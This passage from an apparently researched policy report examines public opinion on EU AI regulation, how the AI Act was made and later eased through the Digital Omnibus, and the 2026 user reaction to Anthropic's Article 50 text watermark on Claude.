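In the Pew survey, trust in the EU to regulate AI also varied widely with people's general view of the EU and their politics. In Poland, 61% of those with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, against 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Germany, 78% of people who do not support Alternative for Germany trusted it, compared with 43% of the party's supporters. In the Netherlands, 85% of people on the left and 61% of those on the right did. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment,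 by contrast, left–right ideology had little effect on which proposals people chose.

The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so the contrast may have several causes. One plausible cause is that Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents were judging an unnamed international proposal and could think about AI alone, while Pew's were also judging the EU. If so, people's existing views of the EU, good or bad, affect their views of its AI rules. A party that opposes the AI Act could then appeal even to voters who have no strong views on AI by presenting the Act as an EU issue.

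The people who most want protection from AI tend to doubt that the regulator will provide it. Lundgren and Tallberg found that those who see AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them badly were the most supportive of safety rules. Pew found that people who are more concerned than excited about AI generally trust the EU less to regulate it. In Greece, 30% of the concerned trusted it, compared with 62% of the excited. The Next Web (2026) reports another Pew survey in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI effectively. People who worry about AI may therefore be the first to feel let down if the rules turn out to be weak.

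Pew asked whether the EU would regulate AI *effectively*, which is a question about results, not the EU's right to rule. Favorable answers are a sign of output legitimacy, but one based on expectations, since most people have not yet experienced any results.

### What happens when the rules have a price

Support for a rule means more if respondents know what they would give up for it. Several pollsters, mostly in the United States, have included this trade-off in their questions. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure.

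The usual objection to strict AI rules in American politics is that they would give China the lead in AI. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 still preferred stricter regulation when presented with this objection. Perhaps voters care less about the lead than politicians do. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 22% of Americans said it was not too important, or not at all important, for their country to be the world leader in developing AI.

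A poll for an advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), went further by attaching a counterargument to each option. Of 1,007 likely voters, 78% chose mandatory safety standards and 8% preferred no regulation. They also chose standards over a ban on more powerful systems, by 66% to 21%. The institute favours regulation and so has an interest in these results, but the figures are close to Gallup's, and the rejection of a ban matches what Lima and colleagues found in Europe.

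None of these polls asked the same question with and without the cost, so they don't show how much the cost reduces support. The closest comparison concerns a different policy. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found 57% support for banning local data centres, but only 38% when the poll offered standards as an alternative. A third of the people who seemed to want a ban had apparently wanted some form of control and chosen the only one offered. Many simple polls on AI rules may have the same flaw.

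Jobs have a clearer effect on opinion. Sacchi and Buzzelli presented people with different scenarios for AI in the workplace. Demand for strict rules was highest when AI destroyed jobs without raising firms' profits, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario changed opinion across the political spectrum, and supporters of the radical right responded to it as much as anyone. Voters who support regulating AI that replaces workers may therefore oppose a rule they believe is keeping new jobs out of their region.

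Information about benefits can weaken support too. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran an online experiment with 2,142 Americans and had some of them read about AI's potential environmental benefits. Those who did became more optimistic about AI's effects on the environment and less supportive of regulating it. The effect of a single survey message may not last, but AI companies can repeat such messages for years and have much to gain from doing so.

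The studies suggest that support for AI rules holds up when the rules would slow development or shrink a national lead, and weakens when a rule seems to keep people from something they can use. Gallup and Change Research asked about drawbacks for the country. They did not ask respondents whether they would pay a higher subscription, or wait six months for a medical tool already available elsewhere. A European facing higher prices or delays would also know which institution to blame, whereas the American respondents had no supranational regulator in mind.

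### How AI rules could still go against opinion

The polls make it unlikely that most people in the EU oppose regulating AI. A majority could still oppose a particular provision, perhaps an outright ban, or oppose the EU for doing too little. The EU has been easing its AI Act, and Sacchi and Buzzelli recount that the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed several obligations for high-risk systems. Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026) reports that this distrust was still widespread in December. If most people want broader rules, the delay may be further from public opinion than the Act was. The usual story of backlash, in which a distant body forces strict rules on reluctant citizens, would then be wrong about who wants the stricter rules. EU laws that harmonise a market also often limit how far a member state may go beyond them, so a common rule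 can constrain a country that wants to be stricter.

The risk that governments will outvote a country whose people object to the content of AI rules seems small so far. Opinion on risk and regulation was very similar in Germany, France and Spain. Trust in the EU varies more, and a Greek or Italian government that lost a vote on AI would find its public more receptive to complaints than a German government would. Outside Europe, the Chinese preference for national rules matters more, because a global body for frontier AI could achieve little without China.

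These surveys mostly record which side people are on and rarely how much the issue matters to them, so minorities who care a great deal are harder to identify. The 12% of Americans who want less regulation could include many developers and investors with a strong motive to organise. The professionals among Lundgren and Tallberg's elite respondents, who care less about safety and may already depend on AI at work, could also include such people. On the other side, some people want certain AI systems banned altogether.

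Public opinion could most easily turn against AI rules after they are adopted, because many people have not yet made up their minds. In *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, Dessewffy (2026) reports that between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about the merits of AI. AI is also a low priority for the public. Americans increasingly want their president and Congress to make it a priority, but they still rank it behind inflation and the economy, and few people anywhere are likely to have changed their vote over a regulatory requirement such as a conformity assessment. The majorities in favour of AI rules are therefore wide but have not yet faced an opposing campaign.

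Events could change public attitudes in either direction. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear power, where public preferences have responded strongly to perceived risks and dramatic events, and they expect attitudes to change as people encounter the technology in daily life. A serious accident would probably increase demand for strict common rules. A rule that removes or spoils a tool people like could reduce it. An early example is the dispute that followed when the AI Act's watermarking rule reached ordinary users. Surveys taken before such rules reach users record opinions on requirements that most respondents have never had to follow.

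## How was the EU AI Act made, and who has objected to it?

Elected politicians passed the AI Act by very large majorities. They left standards bodies, outside experts and Commission officials to decide much of what it requires in practice, and most complaints that the Act is undemocratic concern those decisions. Firms and some governments complain that the Act requires too much, and since 2025 their complaint has had more effect.

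### The votes

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by risk and contained almost nothing on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes how Parliament and the Council added a chapter on these models.

Civil society groups got some of what they wanted. In November 2021 more than 100 of them jointly called for wider bans, and Parliament adopted several of their demands in its negotiating position of June 2023. Two bans remained after negotiations with the Council: one on inferring people's emotions at work or in schools, and one on collecting faces in bulk from the internet for recognition databases. Parliament gave up its full ban on live facial recognition in public places because governments wanted exceptions for the police.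 In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of the most capable models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The compromise put binding duties in the Act and left the details to a code of practice.

Parliament adopted the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and all 27 governments approved it that spring. A national party therefore cannot truthfully tell its voters that other states forced the Act on their country. Elected politicians had strong control at this stage, but outsiders could not easily follow the process. Negotiators settled the last disputes behind closed doors over three days in December 2023, and Parliament then voted on a finished package.

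### What the votes left open

The Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It sets no limit on how often a program that sorts job applications may be wrong, or on how much more often it may be wrong about women than about men. Somebody has to set those limits, and elected politicians have more control over some of the people who do than over others.

| Part of the regime | Who decides | What elected politicians can do |
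|---|---|---|
| The Act itself | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Amend or reject it |
| Changes to the list of high-risk uses | Commission | Parliament or Council can block them |
| Harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC draft, Commission approves | Object afterwards; the Commission rules on the objection |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Independent experts draft, Commission approves | National officials advise; Parliament has no vote |
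| Guidelines | Commission | Criticise them |
| Enforcement on general-purpose models | AI Office, part of the Commission | Question the Commission, or dismiss all of it |
| Enforcement on most other systems | National authorities | Oversee them through national parliaments |

Harmonised standards matter most for high-risk systems. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, to write them. A joint committee of experts appointed by national standards bodies drafts the text and opens it to comment. The Commission reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the Act. The standards are voluntary, but firms that don't follow them have to make their own case that they comply, so most will probably follow them.

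The EU has made product rules like this since 1985, and few people mind that engineers decide how to test a lift. AI standards involve more contestable choices. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for one part of the Act. One reason was that the standard and the Act are based on different ideas of risk. Broadly, the standard covers risks to the organisation that uses it, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. If the Commission had missed this difference, a definition in a technical document could have weakened the Act without a vote.

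Seven Commission officials observe the committee's work but do not vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope and level of detail. This is closer supervision than critics sometimes imply, but it is done by officials, and Parliament and member states can object only after the Commission has published a standard's reference.

By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. Independent experts instead wrote a code of practice, with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the Commission approved it in August 2025. Firms that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, though only standards carry a legal presumption of compliance. In March 2025 several politicians who had negotiated the Act protested that a draft of the code made it optional to assess risks to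 fundamental rights and democracy. They thought the drafters were rewriting what legislators had agreed. The final code requires signatories to consider such risks, but its list of risks that they must always treat as systemic has only four entries, including loss of control and help with biological weapons.

The Commission also publishes guidelines on how to interpret the Act. They do not bind courts, but firms rely on them. In February 2026, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into possible mismatches between the guidelines and the code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026).

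Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Parliament can question the responsible commissioner, but it can only dismiss the Commission as a whole, which takes a two-thirds majority. Elected politicians therefore have the least control over frontier AI, where one institution, the Commission, approves the code of practice, interprets the law and punishes breaches.

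### Who had a say?

The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused thousands of families. It ordered Franciska Manuputty, a single mother, to repay €30,000, and she ended up relying on food banks. In *Regulating AI without the people*, Alrawi (2025) argues that the EU made the AI Act without people like her. Alrawi says that ordinary citizens and small non-profit groups could hardly use the consultations, while industry associations such as DigitalEurope shaped the wording. Alrawi wants member states to hold citizens' assemblies or similar forums before they adopt national AI plans, and wants an observatory, independent of industry, to study the effects of AI in practice.

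Alrawi's article is an opinion piece and does not trace any clause of the Act to a lobbyist. The bans that Parliament won suggest that organised civil society was heard while politicians were writing the law. People whom no organisation represents were heard much less. Only a few hundred citizens, for instance, answered the Commission's 2020 consultation.

The criticism is better supported for standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members of the standards committee came from companies or consultancies. In July it complained to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name the clients they represent.

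The Commission's answer changed over the year. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the group that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC wrote or how they wrote it. The Ombudsman then pointed to a 2016 judgment in which the Court of Justice had required the Commission to monitor such work in detail. The Commission accepted this duty but maintained that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard complies with the law.

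The Commission also defended keeping drafts and working papers secret. In 2024 the Court had ruled that the public has a right to free access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that a draft is not yet law and that releasing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This is a reasonable reading of the judgment, but it means that outsiders can see the full record of a rule only after it takes effect, if at all.

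On the balance of interests, the Commission said that the work needs industry's expertise and that firms are the main users of the resulting standards. It cited a questionnaire within the committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It also pointed to EU grants, including an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC for work on all kinds of standards. The questionnaire seems to contradict the campaigners' count, but an expert listed as independent may well be a consultant. Neither figure shows whom the experts work for, because nobody has to name their clients. The Commission conceded that it holds no official statistics on this.

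The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case in November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and its review of their work was meaningful. She still urged it to press them for more openness. Her decision is good evidence that the Commission did its job properly. But the larger part of the complaint was about whether private committees should be making such choices at all, and an ombudsman does not rule on that.

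### The charge that the Act is a burden

Other scholars, such as Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticise the Act for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness had made a similar point about overlapping digital laws, and gave the complaint more credibility in Brussels than company lobbying alone might have. In June 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for the Act to be paused. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

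Meta refused to sign the code of practice that month, saying it went far beyond the Act. The politicians who protested in March had accused the code's drafters of doing less than the Act required. Both treated the Act, which elected politicians had passed, as the legitimate text and the experts' code as a departure from it.

The US government also put pressure on the EU. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Bloomberg reported in April that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the code. In August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies. That threat covered much more than the AI Act, so it is hard to say how far American pressure explains what the EU did next. Late standards and complaints from European firms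 also pushed the EU in the same direction.

The Commission's case for the Act is that people will use AI more readily if they can trust it. The European Commission's *AI Act* adds that most AI systems pose little or no risk, but that existing law is not enough for the rest. For example, it can be hard to find out why a system rejected a job applicant, and so whether it treated her unfairly. The Commission also insisted that it would not negotiate its digital laws in trade talks. Its spokesman ruled out any pause in July 2025, but the Commission proposed one four months later.

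### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, a package of bills to simplify the EU's digital laws. One bill amended the AI Act, and another would change the rules on data and privacy.

The AI bill postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as machines or medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. It also tightened the Act by banning "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect in December 2026.

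Missing standards were one of the official reasons for the delay. CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards. Delays by a private committee had helped to postpone a law that 523 members of Parliament had voted for. The Commission had proposed to decide for itself when enough standards and guidance were ready, with the new dates as a backstop. Parliament and the Council instead wrote fixed dates into the law, which gave the Commission less discretion than it had proposed.

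Parliament approved the bill in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Abstentions made up 27% of the votes, up from 8% in 2024, so enthusiasm had cooled, but few members voted no. They had a practical reason not to, since rejecting the bill would have left firms with obligations and almost no standards for meeting them. Governments gave the final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the law came into force six days before the original duties would have begun.

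Raposo considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks that Brussels only gained time. Digital rights groups think the bill did real damage. The network European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2025) had objected in advance that reopening the Act would undermine the will of the legislators who had passed it. That argument lost most of its force once Parliament and the Council agreed to the change themselves, even if voters had elected a new Parliament in between. EDRi's later complaint, in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), that the evidence was weak and the process rushed, is harder to dismiss. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* judged that it was too late for a proper assessment of the AI bill, which had reached the last stage of negotiations, but that Parliament's committees could still ask for one on the data bill.

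Six days after the Digital Omnibus appeared, the Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three earlier sets of proposals: an omnibus on companies' sustainability duties, changes to farm policy, and bills against migrant smuggling. In all three cases the Commission had declared the matter urgent and skipped the impact assessment and public consultation that its own rules normally require. The Ombudsman did not examine the Digital Omnibus.

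The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) reports that Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability omnibus, when even the fast-track procedure allows 48. The rules did not define "urgent", so the Commission's leaders could apply the word to almost anything. For the farm law, they justified the haste by the intensity of the protests against EU policy. In trying to calm the protesters, they left out everyone else the change affected. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals* notes that the Commission published its supporting evidence on that law after legislators had approved it.

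The Commission replied that it had objective reasons to act quickly. It promised to record and explain future exceptions, and to publish its evidence within three months of a proposal. In April 2026 it listed the circumstances that could count as urgent, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The groups that had complained thought this far too vague. Anjinho closed the cases in June, welcoming the reply overall but finding the planned steps still unclear.

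### Can the EU lose legitimacy by easing its rules?

The data bill is the part of the package that has been polled on directly. Palstra (2026), in *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech*, reports an online YouGov survey conducted from 11 to 18 November 2026 for People vs Big Tech, a campaign group that opposes the bill. YouGov surveyed adults in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Poland and Spain, with just over 1,000 respondents in most of these countries. Depending on the country, 73% to 87% opposed letting technology firms train AI on people's data without prior consent, even with a right to opt out afterwards. Between 52% and 72% did not trust companies such as Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to protect their data when developing AI.

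The campaign's release paraphrases the questions instead of printing them, and its description suggests that respondents heard nothing in favour of the change. Few people like the idea of a company taking something without permission. Still, the lowest figure is 73%, so a more neutral question would have to change the results a lot to show support.

Some of the respondents' opposition may be to what companies already do. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, a company may use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own. The bill would recognise developing AI as such an interest. People vs Big Tech says that the practice has been illegal until now, but Euronews reports that Meta already relies on legitimate interest to train its AI on Europeans' public posts, and a German court refused to stop it in May 2025.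 The bill is still before Parliament, and a joint committee vote should follow in 2027.

If the poll is roughly right, adopting the bill would loosen a rule against the wishes of most people in these six countries. That could reduce public legitimacy, because people who were promised protection may reasonably feel let down when it is withdrawn. If Schmidt is right about bad process, a hurried procedure would make this worse.

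Several of the six steps towards a backlash are weaker here, however. Few people notice a delay, and an applicant rejected by a program in 2027 will not know that the firm's duties were originally due to begin in 2026. Those who do notice may blame the companies, which were also the subject of the YouGov questions, and so far the organised opposition consists mainly of campaign groups. Opponents also cannot easily blame unelected officials for the delay, since Parliament and 27 governments voted on it. People who want stricter rules can vote against their representatives in the 2029 European election, though they may have lost interest by then.

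Firms and governments mobilised against the AI Act before most of the public had noticed it, and they won a postponement without needing a public backlash. Those who would bear a rule's costs usually organise against it, while people who support it in surveys do not necessarily organise to defend it.

The delay constrains any government that wants the high-risk duties sooner, since the Act generally stops member states from adding their own. That could become a grievance if something went wrong in the meantime. Systems that help decide who receives public benefits count as high-risk, and the duties for them now start in December 2027. The Dutch case shows how much anger such a system can cause, and that people may direct it at their own government rather than the EU. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The tax authority's use of nationality was already illegal,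 so the Act would not have been the only safeguard.

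## What happened when the AI Act's watermarking rule reached ordinary users?

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but left the Act's transparency rules almost on schedule. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers of generative AI to mark the audio, images, video and text that their systems produce, so that machines can detect that the content is artificial. Firms whose systems were already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). This was probably the first part of the Act to change something that many people use every day.

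### What the law asks for

The European Commission wants the marks to reduce deception and manipulation, for example by deepfakes. Images are fairly easy to mark because a firm can attach a signed note to the file. The law professor Edwards (2026) points out in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that copying and pasting text strips out such notes. To keep a mark in copied text, a firm has to put it into the choice of words.

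A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Often several words would do equally well, such as "grey" and "overcast" in a sentence about cold weather, and the model picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a method in which a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. The result still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and count how often the text matches. If, for illustration, ordinary text matched the key in half of these choices and watermarked text in 60%, watermarked text would typically score 120 matches over 200 choices. Ordinary text would reach that score by luck only about once in 350 tries. Over 50 choices, watermarked text would typically score 30, which ordinary text would reach about once in ten tries. Detection is therefore unreliable for short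 passages, and a watermark cannot be added where only one word is right, as in the answer to a sum.

The law exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. The Commission's guidelines give grammar correction as their example of standard editing (Stan, 2026, *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*). They also exclude source code and very short sequences of characters, according to Search Engine Journal.

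As with general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice sets out the details. The Commission published it on 10 June 2026 after consulting on two drafts, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. About 190 organisations signed the code, but only 82 signed its section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

### What Anthropic did

On 10 August Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set out its watermarking plans on a help page, and PPC Land and other outlets reported them. Some early coverage, including *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026), reported that marking had already begun. In a fuller explanation on 14 August, Anthropic wrote that "future" models would carry the watermark. Models launched in the EU on or after 2 August would have it from the first day, and older ones would get it over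 the following months.

Anthropic went further than the law required by watermarking everything a supported model writes, including edits to a person's own text, and by doing so everywhere in the world it offers Claude. Users cannot switch the watermark off.

Watermarking affects proofreading less than many people thought. The American radio host Erick Erickson, who had started using Claude to proofread, complained that his own writing would now carry a mark showing Claude had done the work. But a model that corrects only grammar and punctuation keeps nearly all of the writer's words, so only the corrections can carry the watermark, and there may be too few of them for it to be detected. Translations and summaries are different, because the model chooses most or all of the words. As the computer scientist Oren Etzioni notes in a column for GeekWire, if someone asks Claude to condense a memo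 she wrote herself, the result carries a watermark even though every idea in it is hers. Edwards thinks this is lawful, because a firm may mark edited text even if it does not have to.

Anthropic said it applied the watermark worldwide because it did not yet have a "durable way" to limit it by region. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, finds this hard to believe, since websites routinely treat visitors differently by country. The AI researcher Raschka also asked why the watermark was not limited by region, and a reader replied that the Act covers any firm that offers its system in the EU and that the output may end up there. A press release written in Chicago can be read in Berlin within a minute, so there is some reason to mark it.

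### What people complained about

Some users thought that the watermark would make Claude write worse. They reasoned that if the key influences which word the model picks, the model must sometimes pick a word that is not the best one. Kalina Bontcheva, a University of Sheffield professor who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. She said that the drafters had discussed the threshold with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Her co-chair, Dino Pedreschi, agreed, and a Commission spokesperson also rejected the claim that the rules make AI writing worse.

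Google's tests support the view that watermarking does not make answers worse. Google developed the method on which Anthropic based its own, and compared watermarked with ordinary answers across almost 20 million Gemini responses. Users rated both equally highly, according to CEPA, a think tank. A thumbs-up is a crude measure of prose, and a novelist might notice differences that most users miss. Still, Anthropic's method keeps the odds of each word about the same and changes only how the word is randomly picked, so critics would need to show the damage in actual texts.

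The fear of false accusations is better founded. "We're creating a caste of 'dirty' creators," wrote a Reddit user quoted in Kaur's *What does it mean to put a 'watermark' on AI text?* The user imagined an employer or a thesis supervisor spotting the mark and thinking the worst. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog on academic publishing, also predicts uninformed snap judgements. Masnick objects that a watermark reduces very different uses of AI to a yes or no, and that people hostile to any use of AI will use it to accuse careful writers of cheating. People who write in English as an additional language have particular reason to worry, because they have more to gain from help with their prose.

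Anthropic accepts the objection's factual premise that a detected mark is not conclusive and cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. But this warning is on a help page that a suspicious employer may never read. The co-chairs' replies about quality do not answer the objection. Edwards considers it a problem of social norms and does not blame Anthropic.

In August, however, nobody outside Anthropic could read the watermark, so nobody could yet have used it to accuse anyone, and users were objecting to something that might happen later. Etzioni points out that the marks do not expire, so a tool released in two years could read an essay that a student hands in today. Some users had less sympathetic reasons. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* reports that some admitted they did not want clients or teachers who expected human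 work to find out that they had used AI.

### How large was the reaction?

Ubergizmo's *Claude AI Faces Wave Of Cancellations Over New Invisible Watermark Feature* (2026) is typical of the more dramatic headlines. The evidence for such a wave is posts on X and Reddit, including screenshots of cancelled subscriptions. Nobody appears to have published a representative poll on the watermark or independent figures on subscriptions.

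Anthropic told Business Insider that cancellations had not risen since the announcement. The company has an interest in saying so, but Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* also found no evidence that Anthropic was losing a significant number of customers. People often announce on X that they are leaving an AI company, and in the same week some said they were leaving because of a newspaper article about the chief executive's wife. Gizmodo suggested that the cancellations might be "a blip", or even less.

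Few people were affected directly at the time. MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* reports that about 10% of consumers surveyed in the second quarter of 2026 used Claude and 50% used ChatGPT, which did not yet have a watermark. The posts came from people who use AI to write, while those who might welcome the rule, such as teachers and readers of online reviews, had little reason to post about it. The August reaction therefore shows that a minority disliked the rule intensely, but it does not show what most people think of it.

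Google had already been watermarking text from Gemini without a similar protest, which Edwards finds strange. About 40% of consumers in the MIDiA survey used Gemini, so the number of people affected cannot explain the difference. Publicity probably explains it, because readers cannot see either watermark, and most people would not have known about Claude's if Anthropic had not announced it and presented it as a legal obligation.

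### Whom did users blame?

Most of the posts quoted in the press attack Anthropic. John Ennis, who posts about mathematics and AI, cancelled over the company's "ridiculous watermark idea", and others insulted Anthropic in replies to its posts. Anthropic had given the EU's AI Act as its reason for the watermark, but this does not seem to have shifted much of the anger to the EU. Masnick thinks users were right to be upset but blamed the wrong party. He blames the EU for legislating against a wave of deepfakes that, in his view, never came.

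The EU and Anthropic each deserve part of the blame. The EU decided that AI-generated text must be detectable, and Anthropic decided to apply the watermark to light editing and to users on other continents. A user in Ohio who objects to a watermark on her condensed memo is objecting mostly to Anthropic's decisions, although the company would not have made them at that time without the law. A private company seems to have taken much of the blame, as national governments did in the mad cow crisis.

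One user asked why he, "being a non EU citizen", should have to watermark his work. The United Nations University explains in its account of Claude's watermark that a company that sells in the EU finds it cheaper to have one product for the whole world, so the European rule becomes the global one. Scholars call this the Brussels effect. Apple, for example, changed the iPhone everywhere when an EU law required a common charging port for phones.

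Americans and Indians elect nobody to the European Parliament and have no minister in the Council, so for them the rule has no input legitimacy. But the EU does not claim authority over them. Article 50 binds firms that do business in the EU, and a user in Ohio has no duty to obey it. She can switch to a model without a watermark, such as xAI's Grok, which is easier than leaving a union, but she cannot vote against the rule. Switching would get much harder if every large provider marked its text worldwide. Some people outside the EU may also want what the rule requires, since a similar Californian law on AI-generated content took effect on the same day.

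The protest completed few of the six steps towards a backlash. The rule constrained companies, and there is no sign that any member state had wanted a different policy. Users noticed, and some disliked it strongly, but much of the blame fell on Anthropic rather than the EU. Accounts of the dispute mention no party or campaign that took up the issue, only individuals who cancelled and a few who tried to get round the watermark.

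The developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says removes the watermark from Claude's text. He said he disliked how Claude marks its text and was not trying to help anyone break the law. Edwards concludes that the tool does not breach the AI Act, which puts the duty to mark text on providers, though it might breach Anthropic's terms of service. She doubts that most people will bother with such tools. If they did, the rule would fail even if every provider complied with it.

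### Since August

On 5 October OpenAI set out a narrower approach. It would add a watermark called textGrain to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for users in the EU only, while business customers who build on its models could choose it anywhere (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). OpenAI's own tests show that editing can weaken the mark (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*).

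OpenAI's decision supports Masnick's suspicion that a company can limit a watermark by region. However, text from ChatGPT users elsewhere can still circulate in Europe without a mark. The anger at Anthropic probably doesn't fully explain the decision, because OpenAI was hesitant long before. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* describes an earlier text watermark that the company had built and held back, partly because it might harm people who used its models for benign purposes.

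Anthropic kept its text watermarks after the dispute. *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the help page that started it, now lists 19 models with text watermarks, including some launched well before August. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings.

By the time the transition period ended on 2 December, the more prominent complaint was that the rule did too little for the public. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reports that the large companies are still struggling to let people check whether their tools generated a text. Anthropic offers anyone a free tool for checking files but limits its text detector to regulators, the police, journalists, researchers, educational organisations and some others, while OpenAI is starting with researchers. Scott Aaronson, a former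 OpenAI researcher who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public lacked effective detection tools.

For now, the watermarking rule worries writers without benefiting most readers. A public detector would let readers check for the watermark, but it would also let employers and teachers act on a result that proves much less than they may assume. That could lead to the accusations users feared in August, including against people who have never heard of Article 50.

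## Do people accept EU and global decisions that go against them?

The protest over the watermark showed that some people strongly disliked an EU rule. It could not show whether they would have accepted the rule if they had heard that most Europeans wanted it, because the events of August 2026 can't be repeated with one detail changed. Researchers can test this kind of question with survey experiments, in which they write a short description of a decision, known as a vignette, and randomly vary its details between respondents to see which ones change their answers.

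Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment on AI rules used the same logic, but its respondents chose between proposals. A vignette can instead describe a decision already made against the respondent's wishes, which is when legitimacy is supposed to matter.

### Ratings of invented EU decisions

In late 2018, a team of political scientists asked 4,176 people in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain what they wanted the EU to do in five fields: environmental protection, consumer protection, military cooperation, financial support for weaker economies, and moving refugees between member states. Each person then rated five decisions in these fields, which produced 20,880 ratings. The team told respondents that the decisions were fictitious but asked them to imagine that the EU had taken them. The direction of each decision was random, so about half went against what the respondent had said they wanted.

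In one version, the EU had decided to increase environmental protection at the cost of more regulation for businesses. Most EU citizens and most people in the respondent's country supported the decision. The Commission had consulted the public, just over half of the European Parliament had voted in favour, and every national government had agreed. Other versions reversed one or both public majorities, left out the consultation, gave the decision a large majority in Parliament, or had some governments vote against it, sometimes including the respondent's own. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how legitimate the decision was and how willing they were to accept it. The two ratings were closely correlated and led to the same conclusions.

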